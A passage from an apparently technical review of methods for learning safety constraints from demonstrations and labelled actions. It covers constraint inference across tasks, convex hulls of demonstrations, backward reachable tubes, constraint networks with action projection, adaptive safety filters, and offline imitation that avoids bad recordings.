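Here $c$ ranges from −1 to 1, and the constraint player can choose only functions that give every expert a total of at most zero. The sum also includes policies from earlier rounds, and a regulariser keeps the constraint from changing too abruptly.

With one task, the game tends to forbid too much, as the earlier methods do. Suppose that the learner, which still acts partly at random, spends 2% of its time in the storeroom while crossing the room, and the expert spends none. The difference of +0.02 favours a ban. On the box-fetching task, the learner spends 20% of its time there and the expert 25%, a difference of −0.05. The total is now −0.03, which no longer favours a ban. Both experts avoid the rug, so the second task strengthens the case for forbidding it. A cupboard that no task requires would remain a candidate for a ban,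 however many recordings of these two tasks the learner received.

Identifying the true constraint everywhere requires extremely varied tasks. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct optimal experts as there are pairs of state and action. The constraint must limit every expert, and no expert can be reproducible as a mixture of the others. A 10-by-10 grid with four possible moves would need 400 experts. Kim and colleagues consider this too strong a goal and prove a weaker guarantee. If tasks are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, then with enough of them the agent will, on average over new tasks, be nearly as safe as the expert and collect nearly as much reward. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many tasks. Because the guarantee concerns an average, it can hold even if the agent behaves dangerously on a rare task.

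The first experiments used a single task, in which a simulated four-legged ant earned reward for moving in one direction, subject to either a speed limit or a diagonal boundary. The learner received 20 expert recordings and had to find only a few numbers, because the constraint was restricted to a linear function of the relevant measurement. The baseline was an adaptation of *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*. The original method samples whole trajectories that beat the expert, which is infeasible for episodes of over 1,000 steps, so the adaptation searched for better policies instead and estimated the constraint only once.

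| Constraint | Method | Error in learned constraint | Return compared with expert | True cost compared with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Game, 10 rounds | 0.000 | +72 | −134 |
| Boundary | Single estimate | 0.311 | −385 | +1,958 |
| Speed | Game, 10 rounds | 0.006 | +47 | +22 |
| Speed | Single estimate | 0.246 | +28 | +135 |

The results favour repeated rounds, but they provide little evidence about how the original sampler performs on the small problems for which Chou and colleagues designed it. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to the expert's actions, the learner no longer recovered the constraint exactly, but it still found a policy that earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

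The multi-task experiment put the ant in a maze with walls that it could walk through at a cost of 1 per step. The learner received recordings for ten goals. After one round, its policies matched the experts' return and violations on all ten, and later rounds approximately recovered the maze's layout. A constraint learned from one goal contained false walls that would have blocked more than half the tasks. Learning ten constraints separately and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value at each point, also failed. But all ten goals were in the training data, so the experiment did not test the constraint on a new goal.

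### When the rewards are unknown too

Drivers have different destinations and preferred speeds, and nobody has written down a reward for each driver. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner does not need these rewards if it is more cautious about what it permits.

One method describes each demonstrator's policy by its average totals of certain features and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. Suppose the features are minutes of speeding and minutes of tailgating per trip. Three drivers, all known to comply with some unknown limits, average (4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). A car that averages (2, 1) must also comply, because its averages are midway between those of the first two drivers, and if two drivers both stay within a limit on a weighted sum, so does their average. A car that averages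 (3, 1) might not comply. For example, if speeding plus twice tailgating must not exceed 4, the three drivers score 4, 4 and 0, but this car scores 5.

The policies that are certain to be safe therefore form the convex hull of the demonstrations, meaning all their weighted averages:

$$\mathcal{S} = \Big\{ \pi : \; f(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\, f(\pi_i), \;\; w_i \ge 0, \;\; \sum_i w_i = 1 \Big\},$$

where $f(\pi)$ is the list of feature totals. In the example this is a triangle. Its edges are linear limits, so an ordinary algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning can look for the best policy inside it for any new reward. Lindner and colleagues proved that every policy in the hull is safe, and that for any policy outside it there are constraints that fit all the demonstrations and that the policy breaks. No larger set comes with the same guarantee.

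The proof of safety assumes that every demonstrator complies and that the features include everything the constraint depends on, but the demonstrators need not be good at their tasks. It covers only expected totals, so an occasional trip may still exceed the limits. If the learner has to estimate the totals from recordings, the expected totals may also exceed the limits slightly. For the hull to grow large enough to contain the best safe policy, the demonstrators must also be at least roughly optimal for a sufficiently varied set of rewards.

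Lindner and colleagues also proved that inferring a reward alone, without a constraint, can fail however well the reward explains the demonstrations. The robot that could dash to its target or take a detour shows why. With a limit of one collision per run on average, its best policy was to dash in one run out of three. A reward can make that mixture optimal only if it values both routes equally, but then dashing every time, which causes three collisions per run, is also optimal. A penalty shared between tasks has a similar weakness. In the original task, the two routes tie at a penalty of 0.9 per collision. If the dash earned 16 points and the detour 7, they would tie at a penalty of 3, so no single penalty makes the right mixture optimal in both tasks. Kim and colleagues avoid this problem by weighting their shared constraint separately for each task.

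In tests on 10-by-10 grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells, the hull always produced safe policies, and their return approached the best safe return as demonstrations accumulated. Three methods based on inverse reinforcement learning, including one that knew the true rewards, all produced unsafe policies. Another method, which stored the demonstrators' own policies and chose the best one for each new reward, did as well as the hull until the dynamics changed between training and testing. When 20% of moves were random in the training grid but none were in the test grid, the stored policies produced different totals, and some became unsafe. The hull limits the totals themselves, so the agent could look for a new policy that stayed within those limits.

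In a driving simulator, the learner saw only left and right turns at a junction and then had to drive straight on. In a separate test, it learned among defensive drivers and then met aggressive ones. It stayed safe both times, but needed about 200 demonstrations to earn high returns. With fewer, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the hull, and a default controller kept the car still before the junction, so some of the measured safety came from not driving. Kim and colleagues object that an agent confined to mixtures of expert behaviour may do very badly on a new task. But the car learned to go straight from demonstrations of turns, which suggests that the restriction is less severe than they argue, at least when the features are well chosen.

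### States from which failure is certain

Even unlimited demonstrations of varied tasks may not reveal what the expert was trying to avoid. Imagine a vehicle on a single-lane track that ends at a wall. The only failure is hitting the wall. A vehicle at speed $v$ that can slow down by at most $b$ metres per second in each second needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

to stop. For a car with $b = 8$ and a truck with $b = 4$, the distances are:

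| Speed | Car | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 6.25 m | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 25 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 56.25 m | 112.5 m |

A truck travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 40 metres away has not hit it yet, but can no longer stop in time. A competent driver never gets into that state. So a competent driver told not to hit the wall will drive in exactly the same way as one told not to get so close that stopping is impossible, and their driving cannot reveal which instruction they were given.

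*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves this in general. The backward reachable tube of a set of failure states contains those states and every state from which the agent cannot be sure of avoiding them if disturbances such as wind are as unfavourable as possible. An expert who avoids failure even under the worst disturbances must stay out of the whole tube, and staying out of the tube is enough to avoid failure because the tube contains the failure states. Avoiding the failure states and avoiding the tube therefore have the same optimal policies, so a learner cannot tell from recordings of an optimal expert which constraint the expert was following.

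The paper's proof that an ideal learner recovers exactly the tube assumes that the expert sometimes visits every state outside it. Under that assumption, a perfect classifier forbids only the states that the learner reaches and the expert never does. Real demonstrations miss some harmless states, so a real learner tends to forbid some of these as well as the tube. Combining demonstrations from many tasks reduces the number of states missed.

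Qadri and colleagues ran Kim and colleagues' method on about 200 navigation tasks around a circular obstacle, using two simulated cars. One could reverse faster than the disturbance could push it forwards, so it could nearly always escape, and its tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. The other could reverse only slowly and had a much larger tube. For both cars, the learned constraint resembled the tube a numerical solver had calculated, with errors where demonstrations were sparse. Qadri and colleagues point out that earlier studies mostly used agile robots, for which the tube and the failure states nearly coincide, so the difference was easy to miss.

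The tube depends on the vehicle, so the learned constraint does too. A car that uses the truck's constraint must stay 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, although 25 would be enough. The car is safe but needlessly slow, and on a short track it may have no permitted way to complete its task.

Transferring the constraint from the car to the truck takes more care. At 20 m/s, the car's constraint permits the truck to be 30 metres from the wall, which is too close for the truck to stop in time. A safety check based only on the current state would therefore fail. Training that accounts for future violations would still work, because a truck continuing from that point must eventually enter the car's forbidden zone. To avoid ever entering that zone, the truck has to start braking 50 metres from the wall, the same distance as if the wall itself were the only constraint.

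Qadri and colleagues predict that moving a constraint from a moderately agile system to a less agile one will also cause excessive caution, but this does not follow from their assumptions. They assume that the less agile system's tube contains the other system's tube, so any policy that keeps the less agile system out of its own tube also keeps it out of the smaller one. The extra caution arises only when a constraint moves from a less agile system to a more agile one. Their discussion of transfer is purely mathematical, and they did not train agents with transferred constraints.

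They suggest learning a constraint from each of several systems and keeping only the states that all of them forbid. For the car and the truck, this would leave the car's zone, and adding vehicles with better brakes would shrink that zone further towards the wall. Another option is to use a model of the dynamics during learning. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* does this and states that its method generalises across dynamics. The states that the method can prove forbidden are all true failure states, because a map that marks only the true failure states always fits the data. A robot with different dynamics can safely reuse that part of the map, though it may be only a thin layer at the boundary.

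### Whether a separate constraint is necessary

Learning a constraint usually involves three nested problems: finding a policy, finding the weight $\lambda$ that makes it obey the constraint, and finding the constraint itself. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weight is redundant. The policy sees only the combined reward $r - \lambda c$. A cost of 2 with a weight of 3 has the same effect as a cost of 6 with a weight of 1. If the learner may choose any positive multiple of a cost function, it can absorb the weight into the cost and solve

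$$\max_c \; \min_\pi \; \Big[ J(\pi^E, r - c) - J(\pi, r - c) \Big],$$

which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

They tested this on five simulated robots, most of them with limits on horizontal position, and compared it with Anwar and colleagues' method and an adversarial one. The violation rate was the share of episodes with at least one violation, and return was counted only up to the first violation. Even the basic version had fewer violations than Anwar and colleagues' method on nearly every summary statistic. An extended version added a penalty on any cost assigned to the expert's own behaviour, separate estimates of future reward and future cost, and periodic resets of part of the network. With these changes, the simpler method also earned significantly higher returns overall. Most of the improvement came from the penalty. On the half-cheetah,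 it kept violations near zero even when 80% of the demonstrations contained violations, though so did Anwar and colleagues' method.

The comparison is confounded because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms to train their policies. Hugessen and colleagues tried to run the earlier method with their own algorithm, but the method performed poorly. Results also varied widely between training runs, and on two of the five robots the methods were statistically indistinguishable. Hugessen and colleagues conclude only that the simpler approach is competitive.

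This result differs from that of Lindner and colleagues, whose versions of inverse reinforcement learning were all unsafe, possibly because the tests were different. Lindner and colleagues limited how often an agent could visit certain cells, and an agent may need a mixture of behaviours to make full use of such a limit. Hugessen and colleagues' robots had to perform the same task as the expert, mostly with boundaries they must never cross. A large enough penalty for crossing a boundary is sufficient in that case.

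Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when the task changes. Suppose an unsafe path earns 2 points and a safe path earns 1. The expert takes the safe path, and the learner explains this choice by adding a correction of −1.5 to the unsafe path's reward. The unsafe path is now worth 0.5, so the agent avoids it. In a new environment, the unsafe path earns 2.5 points and the safe path earns 0.5. With the same correction, the unsafe path is worth 1, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint would exclude the unsafe path whatever it earned.

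This held in four gridworlds when the reward for reaching the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15 and the share of random moves rose from 5% to 10%. The learned corrections led to unsafe policies in these new environments, while the learned constraints kept costs near zero and gave returns close to the expert's. The corrections were quicker to learn in the original environments. The theoretical upper bound on the number of samples is higher for a separate constraint by a factor that grows as $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 for a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, though the real difference may be smaller.

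Hugessen and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They propose learning the cost by the simpler method, then treating it as a constraint in a new task and fitting a new weight. In the two-path example, the weight on the correction would rise until the learner preferred the safe path again. This would combine easier training with the protection of a constraint, but their main experiments did not test it on a new task. The result also depends on the learned cost being close to zero for permitted behaviour, because a larger weight magnifies any cost the learner has wrongly assigned to that behaviour.

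The protection that Yue and colleagues proved for a separate constraint covers only hard constraints, and only the states and actions that are forbidden in both environments. If the constraint only has to hold on average, changes in the dynamics can make a transferred cost function unsafe, although the cost function still withstands changes in reward better than a correction does. The agent can stay safe and earn close to the best safe return only if the old and new dynamics are similar.

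## Training a constraint network on permitted and forbidden actions

Labelling individual actions as permitted or forbidden removes the need to infer why an expert avoided something. Learning the constraint becomes a classification problem that requires neither a reward function nor a model of the system. Pham and colleagues train a constraint network that outputs a set of linear limits on the action. A program can use these limits to recognise a forbidden action and find the nearest permitted one.

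### From labels to limits

The network takes a state $s$ and outputs a matrix $G$ and a vector $h$. The agent may take action $x$ if

$$G(s)\,x \le h(s).$$

Each row is one limit, $g_i x \le h_i$. For an action with two components, each limit permits the actions on one side of a straight line, and the allowed set is the region that every limit permits. The limits are linear in the action, but they can depend on the state in any way the network can represent. For example, the limit on a car's acceleration might be lower when another vehicle is close ahead than on an open road.

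Suppose a robot moves across a floor by steps $x = (x_1, x_2)$, and in some state the network outputs the limits $x_1 \le 0.05$ and $x_2 \le 0.06$. Write $c_i = g_i x - h_i$ for the amount by which an action exceeds limit $i$. This number is negative when the action has room to spare. A permitted action should satisfy every limit, so its largest violation should be zero. A forbidden action should break at least one limit, so its smallest satisfaction margin should be zero. This gives the training loss:

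$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} \max_i \; \max(0,\, c_i) & \text{if the action is permitted,}\\[1mm] \min_i \; \max(0,\, -c_i) & \text{if the action is forbidden.} \end{cases}$$

For the two limits above, four labelled actions have these losses:

| Action | Label | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.08, 0.02) | permitted | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| (0.02, 0) | forbidden | −0.03 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
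| (0.02, 0.02) | permitted | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0 |
| (0.08, 0.09) | forbidden | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 |

The permitted action (0.08, 0.02) is 0.03 beyond the limit on $x_1$. The forbidden action (0.02, 0) is 0.03 inside that limit and 0.06 inside the other. Only the smaller margin counts, because exceeding either limit is enough to make an action permitted.

If the first two actions come from different states, the network can learn a different limit for each. If they come from the same state, moving the limit on $x_1$ doesn't reduce the total loss. At 0.05 the losses are 0.03 and 0.03, at 0.08 they are 0 and 0.06, and the total is 0.06 everywhere in between. The network has to change the direction of the limit. The limit $x_2 \ge 0.01$, or $-x_2 \le -0.01$ in the standard form, admits the permitted action, excludes the forbidden one and brings the total loss to zero.

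The loss has no margin, so it is zero for a forbidden action that lies exactly on a limit. Such an action still satisfies $Gx \le h$, so the agent may take it. In *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, Chen, As and Krause (2025) use a similar loss with a margin, which requires safe examples to lie at least a set distance inside every limit and unsafe ones at least that distance outside one of them.

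### Correcting a proposed action

Once the network has produced its limits, a quadratic program finds the allowed action closest to the action $\tilde{x}$ that the policy proposes:

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx \le h .$$

With the limits $x_1 \le 0.05$ and $x_2 \le 0.06$, projection changes a proposed action of (0.08, 0.02) to (0.05, 0.02). A proposed action of (0.08, 0.09) breaks both limits and becomes (0.05, 0.06). An action that already satisfies the limits stays the same. The allowed set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so there is always exactly one nearest allowed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) notes that engineers commonly approximate safe sets with convex ones, partly because the nearest action is unique and partly because convex sets are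 simple to describe and fast to compute with. Projection is one of several ways to enforce a constraint.

The correction step came from *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017), which required engineers to write $G$ and $h$ by hand, for example from the maximum speed of each joint. The paper also showed how much the size of the collision penalty matters without such limits. With a penalty of 20 points per collision, a simulated two-joint arm never learned to avoid an obstacle, and with 1,000 it stayed near its starting position. The arm earned similar rewards with penalties of 100 and 200, but had half as many collisions with 200.

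Linear limits can also come from measurements. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that Dalal and colleagues introduced in 2018. A random policy first collects data on how each action changes a measured cost, such as closeness to an obstacle. A network then learns weights $w(s)$ for the approximation

$$c(s_{t+1}) \approx c(s_t) + w(s_t)^\top x_t .$$

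The next state should have a cost of at most zero. If the current cost is −0.1 and the weights are (2, 0), this requires $-0.1 + 2x_1 \le 0$, which again gives the limit $x_1 \le 0.05$. This method needs a number that measures danger in every state, whereas the network of Pham and colleagues needs only labels.

### Two practical repairs

The loss as written has a useless solution in which every entry of $G$ and $h$ is zero. Every $c_i$ is then zero, and so is the loss for every example, but the limits exclude nothing. The network can also cut the loss a thousandfold without moving the boundary, by dividing $G$ and $h$ by 1,000.

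Pham and colleagues considered dividing each row the network produced by its length, but found that the network's outputs could then grow without bound or shrink until they caused numerical errors. They instead made the network output angles. In two dimensions, a row is $(\cos\phi, \sin\phi)$, which has length 1 for any $\phi$. In $n$ dimensions, $n-1$ angles determine the row, so each limit takes $n$ numbers, including $h_i$. Because each row has length 1, $c_i$ is also the distance between the action and the boundary, and its sign shows which side the action is on.

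The limits can also contradict each other. If one requires $x_1 \le 0.01$ and another $x_1 \ge 0.02$, no action satisfies both, and the quadratic program has no solution. Such limits can appear because an empty allowed set has zero loss on every forbidden example. To rule this out, the authors chose a point $\hat{x}$ that must always be allowed and wrote

$$h = G\hat{x} + h_+, \qquad h_+ \ge 0 .$$

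At $x = \hat{x}$ this gives $Gx \le h$ whatever the network outputs for $G$. The numbers in $h_+$ are the distances from $\hat{x}$ to each boundary. They are restricted to between 10% and 100% of half the action range, so for steps between −0.1 and 0.1, each boundary is between 0.01 and 0.1 away from $\hat{x}$.

The simplest choice is $\hat{x} = 0$, but this is not always safe. For an agent controlled by forces, zero force means coasting, possibly into a wall. A fixed point can also prevent the network from fitting the labels. With $\hat{x} = 0$ and a minimum distance of 0.01, no set of limits fits both (0.08, 0.02) as permitted and (0.02, 0) as forbidden in the same state. The network can instead learn $\hat{x}$ along with the limits. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026), which covers known allowed sets, computes an interior point for any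 bounded convex set, so it does not need to assume that zero is allowed.

A guaranteed interior point ensures that the agent always has an allowed action, but that action may still be dangerous. If a vehicle is too close to a wall to stop in time, every action leads to a crash, but the network still classifies some as allowed.

### The maze experiment

Pham and colleagues tested the method in a square world with sides of length 2 and a hole in the middle. The agent had to reach a randomly placed target in steps of up to 0.1 in any direction. It earned 10 points for arriving and lost 10 for touching the outer border or the hole, either of which ended the episode. It also lost a little at every step, and more when it was far from the target.

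A person steered the agent with a mouse, without instructions about which route to take. The 500 resulting trajectories supplied 7,228 permitted actions, about 14 per trajectory. The 15,994 forbidden examples were of two kinds. Some were steps of the maximum length, tried in various directions from each recorded position, that led straight into the border or the hole. The others reversed each recorded move, so if the person had moved the agent from A to B, moving from B back to A was labelled forbidden.

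The network learned two limits for each state. Each training batch contained 32 permitted and 32 forbidden examples so that the larger group would not dominate. Pham and colleagues then used the trained network to correct an agent's actions during reinforcement learning. This agent earned more reward from the start than one trained without limits, because it avoided penalized collisions, and it still earned more at the end of training. The researchers reported the comparison as reward curves, without separate violation rates. They also published the code and the reference data for the maze.

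Labelling reversed moves as forbidden makes the result harder to interpret. If the agent moved safely from A to B, stepping back to A returns it to a place where it was safe a moment earlier, so the step breaks no rule. If each recorded move supplied one reversed example, these examples made up about 45% of the forbidden set. The network also received the target's position, so it could learn to forbid moves away from the target. Some of the gain in reward may therefore have come from guidance towards the target, and the experiment included no comparison without the reversed moves.

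The authors acknowledge that this way of making forbidden examples works only in a simple environment. The agent in the maze has no momentum, so a single step shows whether a move fails. If forces controlled the agent, a fatal acceleration might cause a collision ten steps later, which a one-step test would not detect. Trying many actions at every position also requires a simulator and few dimensions. An arm with seven joints and ten possible commands per joint has ten million actions to test in each state. For harder tasks, the authors developed a method that generates both permitted and forbidden examples without an expert.

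### One convex set per state

Suppose an agent facing a pillar can step past it on the left or right, but hits it by stepping straight ahead. A convex set that contains the left and right steps also contains every step on the line between them, and some of those may hit the pillar. A network whose permitted actions form a convex set therefore has to forbid one of the safe sides or permit a collision. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that safe actions in driving and robotics often form separate regions, because of obstacles or limits on how the machine can move.

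The number of limits matters too, and the designer has to choose it in advance. In a dead end with walls on three sides, the agent needs three limits, but the network used in the maze had only two.

Work by Chen and colleagues suggests how much accuracy the linear form loses, though in a very different setting. They classified text as safe or unsafe from the internal activations of three language models. Linear limits on learned features of those activations classified 84% to 91% of test examples correctly. An ordinary neural network with the same number of parameters did 2 to 6 percentage points better, although adding five layers to it removed most of that advantage. Many of the linear limits hardly ever excluded anything in the training data.

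Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) studied this redundancy in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. When training started from limits in random directions, the best number of limits for a small language model ranged from 5 to 25 across 14 categories of harmful text, and for some categories the extra limits duplicated existing ones. When they instead used a sparser set of features and started from clusters of unsafe examples, two limits worked best in 10 of the 14 categories, but accuracy was often slightly lower than with the best random start.

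Uehara and colleagues also replaced flat limits with cones, each with a learned tip, direction and width. An example is forbidden if it lies inside any cone, so the safe region outside them need not be convex. In the pillar example, a narrow cone could cover the steps straight ahead and leave both sides open. Cones are harder to train than flat limits. When they trained direction and width together from the start, the cones widened to 90 degrees on each side, which turned them back into flat limits. They therefore trained the direction first, then the width, and finally everything together. On one language model, this three-phase schedule reached at least 93% accuracy in every category, while a two-phase schedule fell to 54% in the worst category. They did not test cones on robot actions.

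Another option is to replace explicit limits with a classifier. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, train one that predicts whether a state is permitted and can represent curved boundaries. In three simulated environments, their method learned more accurate constraints and safer policies than a baseline. But a state classifier does not directly provide the nearest permitted action. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (2025) works with allowed action sets of any shape but takes the set as given, so learning the set would require a separate method.

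### Unfamiliar states

A constraint network outputs limits even for states unlike any in its training data, and nothing in the output shows whether those limits are reliable.

Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, address this problem for another kind of learned filter. Their filter estimates how safe a proposed action is and switches to a learned backup policy when the estimate falls below a threshold. After each step, the next observation shows whether the estimate was too optimistic. The algorithm keeps a record of past overestimates and demands a safety margin large enough to cover most of them. A number $\alpha_t$ sets the share it may leave uncovered, and changes after every step:

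$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t),$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the last overestimate exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise. With the authors' values of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, an error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which makes the filter more cautious, and a step without an error raises it by 0.01. The two effects balance when one step in five is an error, so the long-run error rate approaches 20%.

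This is a soft guarantee. It covers the average over a long run and does not prevent a particular accident, and the authors do not certify that the backup policy is safe. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles using only camera images:

| Controller | Unsafe steps per 1,000 | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 287 | 5.9 |
| Fixed threshold | 140 | 1.2 |
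| Adaptive threshold, $\alpha = 0.2$ | 36 | 1.2 |

The adaptive threshold cut unsafe steps by about three quarters without reducing the number of goals reached, but both filters made the car much less useful than it was with no filter. The counts of unsafe steps come from the learned safety estimate itself, so they do not show how often the car actually hit something.

A more cautious approach is to treat unfamiliarity itself as a danger. Huriot and colleagues describe a 2025 method called UNISafe, which adds unfamiliar regions to the set of failures the agent must avoid. They object that this method can keep the agent out of new but harmless places.

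Statistical guarantees are also difficult because changing a filter changes which states the agent visits. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) adjusts the switching threshold using calibration data, then checks safety again on the states the adjusted system reaches, because those states no longer match the calibration data.

### Wrong labels

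The loss treats every label as correct. If two people label the same action in the same state, one as permitted and the other as forbidden, the network can reduce the loss on both labels to zero by placing a limit that passes exactly through the action. The quadratic program will then allow the agent to take that action.

Program-generated labels can be systematically wrong. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) compared several ways of labelling the states of a simulated pendulum. One method applied actions to the expert's states and labelled the resulting states unsafe. Where the expert's states were close together, many of the states labelled unsafe were right beside safe ones. The reversed moves in the maze carry the same risk, because they lead back to places the person had visited. In the pendulum comparison,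 labels from a constraint learned with the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues came closest to the true labels, judging by eye.

*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) trains a network using only labels on whole recordings, not on single actions. The network gives each step a factor between 0 and 1, and the product of the factors is the predicted probability that the recording is still acceptable. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.98, the product is 0.49, and the second step accounts for almost all of the fall. Training adjusts the factors to make the products match the labels. The negative logarithm of each factor is then used as the cost of that step, which gives costs of about 0.01, 0.69 and 0.02 in this example. The method assumes that a violation is irreversible, so later good behaviour cannot make a recording acceptable again.

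Low and colleagues flipped some of the labels in tests on four simulated tasks, each with 1,000 labelled recordings. With up to 10% of the labels wrong, the true cost stayed near or below the limit and return fell only slightly. With 20% wrong, the cost rose modestly on some tasks. They also ran a small test with a human annotator, who watched 100 recordings of a half-cheetah robot per training run and marked those in which it fell over. The robot then stayed upright in 20 of 30 test episodes, compared with 15 and 10 for two other methods trained on the same number of labels.

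## Imitating good recordings while avoiding bad ones

Labelled recordings can also train a policy directly, without an explicit constraint, to imitate the good recordings and avoid the behaviour in the bad ones. In 2016, Kyriacos Shiarlis, João Messias and Shimon Whiteson did this by extending inverse reinforcement learning to include failed demonstrations. Their method describes behaviour by features, such as how close a robot comes to people. It searches for a reward that makes the agent's average features match those of successful demonstrations and differ from those of failed ones. Whenever the reward changes, the method must compute a new policy, which requires a model of the environment or practice in it.

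Offline methods learn only from the recordings, by comparing how often each state-action pair occurs in different sets of them. The visitation distribution $d(s,a)$ measures this frequency, with $d^G$ for the good recordings, $d^B$ for the bad ones, $d^U$ for a large unlabelled archive, and plain $d$ for the agent's policy.

### Bad recordings and an unlabelled archive

SafeDICE, which Youngsoo Jang and colleagues introduced in 2023, works by subtraction. It assumes that a share $p$ of the archive resembles the labelled bad recordings and that the rest is good. The good part of the archive then has the distribution

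$$\frac{d^U - p\,d^B}{1-p}.$$

Suppose that half the archive is bad ($p = 0.5$) and that some action makes up 10% of the archive's steps. If it makes up 5% of the steps in the bad recordings, its share of the good part is (0.1 − 0.025)/0.5, or 15%, so the learner should choose it 1.5 times as often as it appears in the archive. If it makes up 20% of the steps in the bad recordings, its share of the good part is zero, and the learner ignores it. But if the designer wrongly sets $p$ to 0.6, this second share comes out as −5%, which is impossible.

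These frequencies are unknown in practice, so the program trains a classifier to tell steps in the bad recordings from steps in the archive. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a step the probability $c$ of being from the bad set, then $d^B/d^U = c/(1-c)$. According to Burnwal and colleagues, SafeDICE uses the logarithm of the resulting weight as a reward, works out which steps lead to good behaviour later, and clones the archive with more weight on those steps.

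*OSIL* argues that SafeDICE treats recordings as either safe or unsafe, whereas real archives also contain everything in between. In OSIL's tests, SafeDICE did about as well on most tasks as simply cloning the behaviour in the whole archive.

Hoang, Mai and Varakantham (2024), in *UNIQ*, have a different objection: whatever remains after the subtraction may not be worth imitating. Their method moves the policy as far as possible from the bad recordings. It looks for a reward function $r$ and a policy $\pi$ that together solve

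$$\min_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{d^B}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - H(\pi) + \psi(r),$$

where $H$ is the policy's entropy and $\psi$ keeps the rewards from growing without limit. Unlike in adversarial imitation, the two work together to widen the same gap, since the reward is low on the bad recordings and the policy seeks out high reward. The price is that the problem is no longer convex, so training may settle on a solution that is not the best one. Because there are few bad recordings, the program estimates their average from the archive, weighting each step by $d^B/d^U$. At the end it clones the archive, with more weight on actions of higher learned value.

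The authors tested UNIQ on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons among hazards. With an archive of 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe recordings, the average return and cost per episode were:

| Task | Cloning the archive | SafeDICE | UNIQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | return 27.1, cost 48.8 | 27.0, 46.8 | 23.4, 27.1 |
| Car, goals | 34.1, 52.0 | 33.5, 50.5 | 27.9, 31.0 |
| Point robot, buttons | 29.2, 118.7 | 28.8, 114.6 | 10.3, 19.1 |
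| Car, buttons | 21.0, 191.4 | 21.4, 198.1 | 5.1, 65.8 |

UNIQ had by far the lowest costs, but on the button tasks it lost about two thirds or more of the return. Hoang and colleagues explain that almost everything that earned a high return in those recordings was also unsafe, so a policy that avoided it could earn little. In a separate test, UNIQ had lower costs than a policy cloned from safe recordings alone, because cloning does not teach a policy what to avoid.

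The quality of the archive affected the result, although in theory the weights should correct for it. Across three archives with different shares of safe recordings, the car's average cost on the goal task ranged from 15.4 to 53.1. A likely reason is that the last step still copies actions from the archive.

### Good and bad recordings together

A learner that also has a good recording no longer has to guess what to do instead. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, introduced a method called ContraDICE that minimises

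$$f(d) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^B).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^G)$ is large when the agent often does things that are rare in the good recordings. Training moves the agent's behaviour towards the good recordings and away from the bad ones, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on the distance from the bad ones. The distribution $d$ must also be physically possible, since an agent cannot leave a state more often than it enters it.

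Subtracting one divergence from another usually makes a problem hard, because the result can have many local minima. Writing out both divergences shows why this one is manageable:

$$f(d) = (1-\alpha)\sum_{s,a} d \log d \;+\; \sum_{s,a} d\,\big(\alpha \log d^B - \log d^G\big).$$

The second sum is linear in $d$, and the first is convex, or bowl-shaped, when its factor $1-\alpha$ is not negative. The whole function is therefore convex for $\alpha \le 1$, so any local minimum is global. For $\alpha > 1$, the function is concave. Convexity also makes it possible to replace the condition on physically possible distributions with multipliers. With most other measures of divergence, the two $d \log d$ terms would not combine in this way, and the problem might not be convex.

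The archive enters through a second rearrangement:

$$f(d) = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d \,\|\, d^U) - \mathbb{E}_{d}[\Psi], \qquad \Psi = \log\frac{d^G}{d^U} - \alpha \log\frac{d^B}{d^U}.$$

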